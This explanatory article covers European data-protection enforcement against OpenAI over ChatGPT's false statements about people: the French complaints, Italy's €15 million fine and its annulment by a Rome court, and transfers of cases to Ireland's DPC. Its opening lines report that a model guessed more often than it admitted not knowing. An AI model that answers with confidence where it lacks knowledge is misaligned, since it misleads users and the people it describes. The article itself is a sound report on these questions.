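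The test covers general facts, not biographies, and these rates are not the share of all answers that are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so there were fewer questions it could not answer. On those questions, it still guessed more often than it admitted not knowing.

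## How European regulators handled the complaints against OpenAI

People can complain to the data protection authority in their own country, but that authority does not always decide the case. Article 55 of the GDPR lets each national authority enforce the law on its own territory. Under Article 56, however, if a company processes data across borders and has an establishment in the EU, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment leads the case. This system is known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority must show its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and the EDPB settles any serious disagreement between them.

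When Bothorel complained in April 2023, the one-stop shop did not apply to OpenAI, so the CNIL could itself investigate and fine the company. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024, according to a judgment by the Tribunale di Roma (2026). A new privacy policy took effect the same day and made the Irish company the controller for users in most of Europe. Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had already done the same, as ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* noted.

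The GDPR does not specify what happens to an open case when a company gains a main establishment in the EU. Under a July 2019 EDPB opinion, requested by the French and Swedish authorities, the case moves to the authority in that establishment's country unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The CNIL therefore had about ten months to decide the five French complaints before it was likely to lose the lead on them.

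### Four responses in spring 2023

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted without waiting for a complaint. On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports about the bug prompted the Garante to investigate, and its concerns soon extended to false statements about people. Its order against OpenAI was dated 30 March and became public the next day.

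On 11 April, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which are listed in the regulator's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). One condition, which dealt with Bothorel's problem, required OpenAI to offer an online tool through which people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, could have false data about them corrected in its answers. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data.

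OpenAI replied on 28 April, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again that day. The company had created a form that Europeans generally could use to object or request erasure. It was still researching how to correct data, but people could send correction requests through the same form or by email. Within about three weeks of his complaint, Bothorel therefore had a new way to ask OpenAI for erasure, as a result of the Italian order rather than the French procedure.

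Spain's authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative on 13 April, the day the CNIL announced its procedure. The EDPB set up its task force the same day to help national authorities cooperate and exchange information, as Blocman reported. The task force could not decide complaints or fine OpenAI. It drew up a joint list of questions about the company's practices, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

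The French procedure was the only one of the four that began with complaints, which gave Bothorel a small advantage. An authority that receives a complaint has to investigate it to an appropriate extent and tell the complainant about the progress and outcome, although it does not have to tell the public. When an authority investigates on its own initiative, it can choose what to look at and does not have to reply to any individual.

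### The Italian fine

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024 and published the decision on 20 December. The fine had three parts:

- €9 million for failing to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began, for telling people too little about how it used their data, and for not checking users' ages;
- €5.68 million for failing to run a public information campaign as the Garante had ordered in April 2023;
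- €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.

Chiara (2025) reports in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that OpenAI had reported the breach to the Irish authority and assumed that the regulator would inform its counterparts. The Garante rejected this explanation because the one-stop shop did not yet apply.

None of the Garante's €15 million fine was for inaccuracy. Chiara lists Article 5(1)(d) among the breaches in his introduction, but he explains in his later section on accuracy that the Garante sent that question to Ireland.

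The Garante had accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle because ChatGPT was producing false answers on 30 March 2023. OpenAI replied that it had warned users since launch not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source. It also described measures at each stage, from removing unreliable text before training to letting people report errors afterwards. It argued that no language model could be completely accurate, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the main services.

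The Garante followed the EDPB task force in holding that warnings did not release OpenAI from the accuracy principle. It did not decide whether OpenAI had done enough, because it considered the legal question far from resolved and OpenAI's measures were still changing. It therefore classed the alleged breach as a continuing one, still under way when Ireland's DPC took the lead on 15 February 2024. In support, it quoted OpenAI's own statement that its accuracy measures were in constant development. The Garante sent the accuracy file to the DPC and kept the breaches it considered finished before that date.

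### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds. In March 2025, the Tribunale di Roma suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to issue it. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

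The case depended on how to interpret the EDPB's 2019 opinion. The Garante read it as transferring only continuing breaches to the new lead authority, because the EDPB had written that the issue arose "mainly" with such breaches. The court disagreed, saying that "mainly" does not mean "only". Continuing breaches last longer, so a company is more likely to move while a case about one is open, but it can also move during a case about a finished breach. The court added that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the merits of a case before deciding which authority could hear it. The distinction could also split one case among several authorities, as had happened here.

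The court ruled that Italy could not act, but Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that it did not explain how Ireland could have power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland has no such power, no authority can penalise that conduct. A company could then launch a product from outside the EU, wait for investigations to start and set up a subsidiary before they finished.

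The objection is strong for a single past event, such as the unreported data breach. It matters less for accuracy, because ChatGPT went on making false statements about people after February 2024, and Ireland can investigate those. Bothorel's complaint could still be left with no regulator to investigate it if ChatGPT had stopped giving the false details about him by then.

A single first-instance judge issued the judgment, and in June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). No appeal appears to have been announced since.

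### What happened to the French complaints

The last detailed public statements relevant to the CNIL's procedure came from Vallet, in a talk in June 2023, and Denis, at a hearing that September. Neither announced a result. There appears to be no public record of a decision on the five complaints, a closure of the procedure or a transfer to Ireland.

The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024) lists the AI action plan of 16 May and an October consultation on training data among the year's main events, but not the ChatGPT procedure. This omission is weak evidence of what happened to the case, because the list covers only highlights. The report also shows why a complaint could end without publicity. The CNIL received 16,433 complaints in 2023, about twice as many as in 2017, and imposed 42 sanctions. Denis wrote in the foreword that she preferred bringing organisations into compliance to punishing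 them.

The CNIL most likely passed the complaints to the Irish DPC. The Garante and the Rome court disagreed about breaches that had already ended, but under either view, from 15 February 2024 the DPC was responsible for any undecided complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy. The court noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland, but it did not name them, so the judgment does not prove that the CNIL was one of them.

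France is not unusual in having published no result. In Poland, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik also complained in 2023 about false biographical details from ChatGPT, and the Polish authority opened an investigation. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that by March 2026, only Italy's Garante had published a final decision on OpenAI's conduct around the launch of ChatGPT. Shortly after the Italian fine, according to the paper, a representative of another European authority said that its own decision was ready and should appear imminently, but it had still not been published.

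### What a complainant can do about silence

Article 78 of the GDPR lets complainants challenge in court a binding decision on their complaint, including a rejection. They can also sue if the competent authority does not handle the complaint, or does not inform them of its progress or outcome within three months. The case goes to the courts of the authority's country, which for the CNIL means the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

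The three-month rule sets no deadline for a final decision, so an authority can comply by writing that it is still investigating. Because such letters are private, the lack of public news about Bothorel's complaint does not show that the CNIL has failed to keep him informed.

A challenge to a closed complaint can examine the authority's handling of it in more detail. In imirhil.fr's *Mémoire en requête*, a complainant asked the Conseil d'État to review a case against the telecoms company Bouygues Telecom. He had complained on 13 December 2023 about a marketing email sent without his consent. Sixteen days later, the CNIL wrote to him that it had reminded the company of the law on tracking pixels, which are tiny images that can show whether someone has opened an email. He treated this letter as a decision to close the case.

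If the DPC now leads on Bothorel's complaint, the CNIL remains his point of contact. Under Article 60, the CNIL would also formally adopt any decision to reject the complaint, so he could challenge the rejection in France. He would have to go to the Irish courts to challenge a DPC decision against OpenAI, for example because he thought the remedy too weak. Article 79 also lets him sue OpenAI in a French court without waiting for either authority.

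### Complaints that reached Ireland

One complaint transferred to Ireland came from the Netherlands. The complainant had asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of their data, including any used to train its models, and was unhappy with the answer. They complained to the Dutch authority that October, when OpenAI still had no recognised EU establishment. The Dutch authority sent the case to Dublin on 2 April 2024, less than seven weeks after Ireland became the lead regulator for OpenAI. The French complaints could have been transferred in the same way.

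According to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the Data Protection Commission wrote to OpenAI about the case in September 2024. OpenAI then sent the complainant a copy of the data it held and more information about training. The complainant replied the next day that they were still dissatisfied, and raised their right to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI answered that it had no index of the people in its training data, but that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found the complainant's. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training.

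The DPC considered the dispute resolved and asked the complainant to say if they disagreed. It received no reply, so it treated the complaint as withdrawn under Irish law. The record describes this as an amicable resolution of the entire complaint, but the complainant's last known message expressed dissatisfaction. They may have been satisfied with OpenAI's final answer, or they may have given up.

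The Dutch case concerned access to data and objection to training, so it did not test the accuracy principle, but it does show how a complaint like Bothorel's could end. The DPC first considers whether the two sides are likely to settle. It regards complaints about failed attempts to use GDPR rights as particularly suitable for settlement when there is "an obvious solution". For a wrong birth date, OpenAI could correct or block the answer. That might satisfy Bothorel, but the DPC could then close the case without ruling on whether the false date had broken the law, leaving the question open for others.

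noyb has a better chance of obtaining a ruling on accuracy, because its complaint over Max Schrems's birthday asks for an investigation and a fine. The DPC had already taken the lead on OpenAI when noyb filed in Austria, but noyb asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop shop. The authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In September 2024, it concluded that the case was not for Austria alone, and on 20 January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the DPC. noyb's case log still listed it as pending in late 2025, about 19 months after filing, and no decision appears to have been published since.

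The DPC's workload is growing. Irish Legal News' *Data protection complaints surge by 45 per cent* (2026) reported that it received 16,160 new cases in 2025 and concluded 11,734. It concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority. noyb has long accused the DPC of being soft on big American companies, and says that only 0.6 per cent of the fines the DPC announced were collected, according to PPC Land. Part of the reason is that companies do not have to pay while a court appeal is pending.

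The DPC has acted faster on AI training. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and that August it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of posts to train its chatbot Grok, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. X agreed to stop permanently, while Meta resumed in May 2025 with more safeguards. In both cases the DPC could ask a company to stop using a particular set of data. A complaint about false answers is harder to settle this way, because nobody can list in advance every false statement a chatbot might make.

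### Bothorel's amendments on the CNIL's role in AI

In March 2025, Bothorel took up the CNIL's role in AI again, this time as a legislator. A bill on simplifying economic life would give the CNIL a mandate to promote innovation, and the Senate had expanded the government's original text.

In *Amendement n° CS748*, Bothorel (2025) proposed deleting the provisions on promoting innovation in AI because the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, had given an unfavourable opinion on them. He also thought it premature to write a role for the CNIL into the bill while the government was still deciding which French authorities would enforce the EU's AI Act. As a fallback, in *Amendement n° CS966*, Bothorel (2025) proposed returning to the government's original wording on the CNIL's mandate. He withdrew both amendments.

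Bothorel and his fellow deputy Jean Terlier also proposed a narrower amendment, *Amendement n° CS224* (Terlier and Bothorel, 2025), which passed. It cut the end of one paragraph on the CNIL's role, again to restore the government's text. They argued that the Senate's changes were premature because the AI Act already divided supervision among several national authorities.

Bothorel was therefore cautious about giving the CNIL new tasks in AI, two years after asking it to act against an AI company. The two positions are compatible because his amendments concerned the promotion of innovation and the division of work under the AI Act, and would have left the CNIL's power to handle GDPR complaints unchanged.
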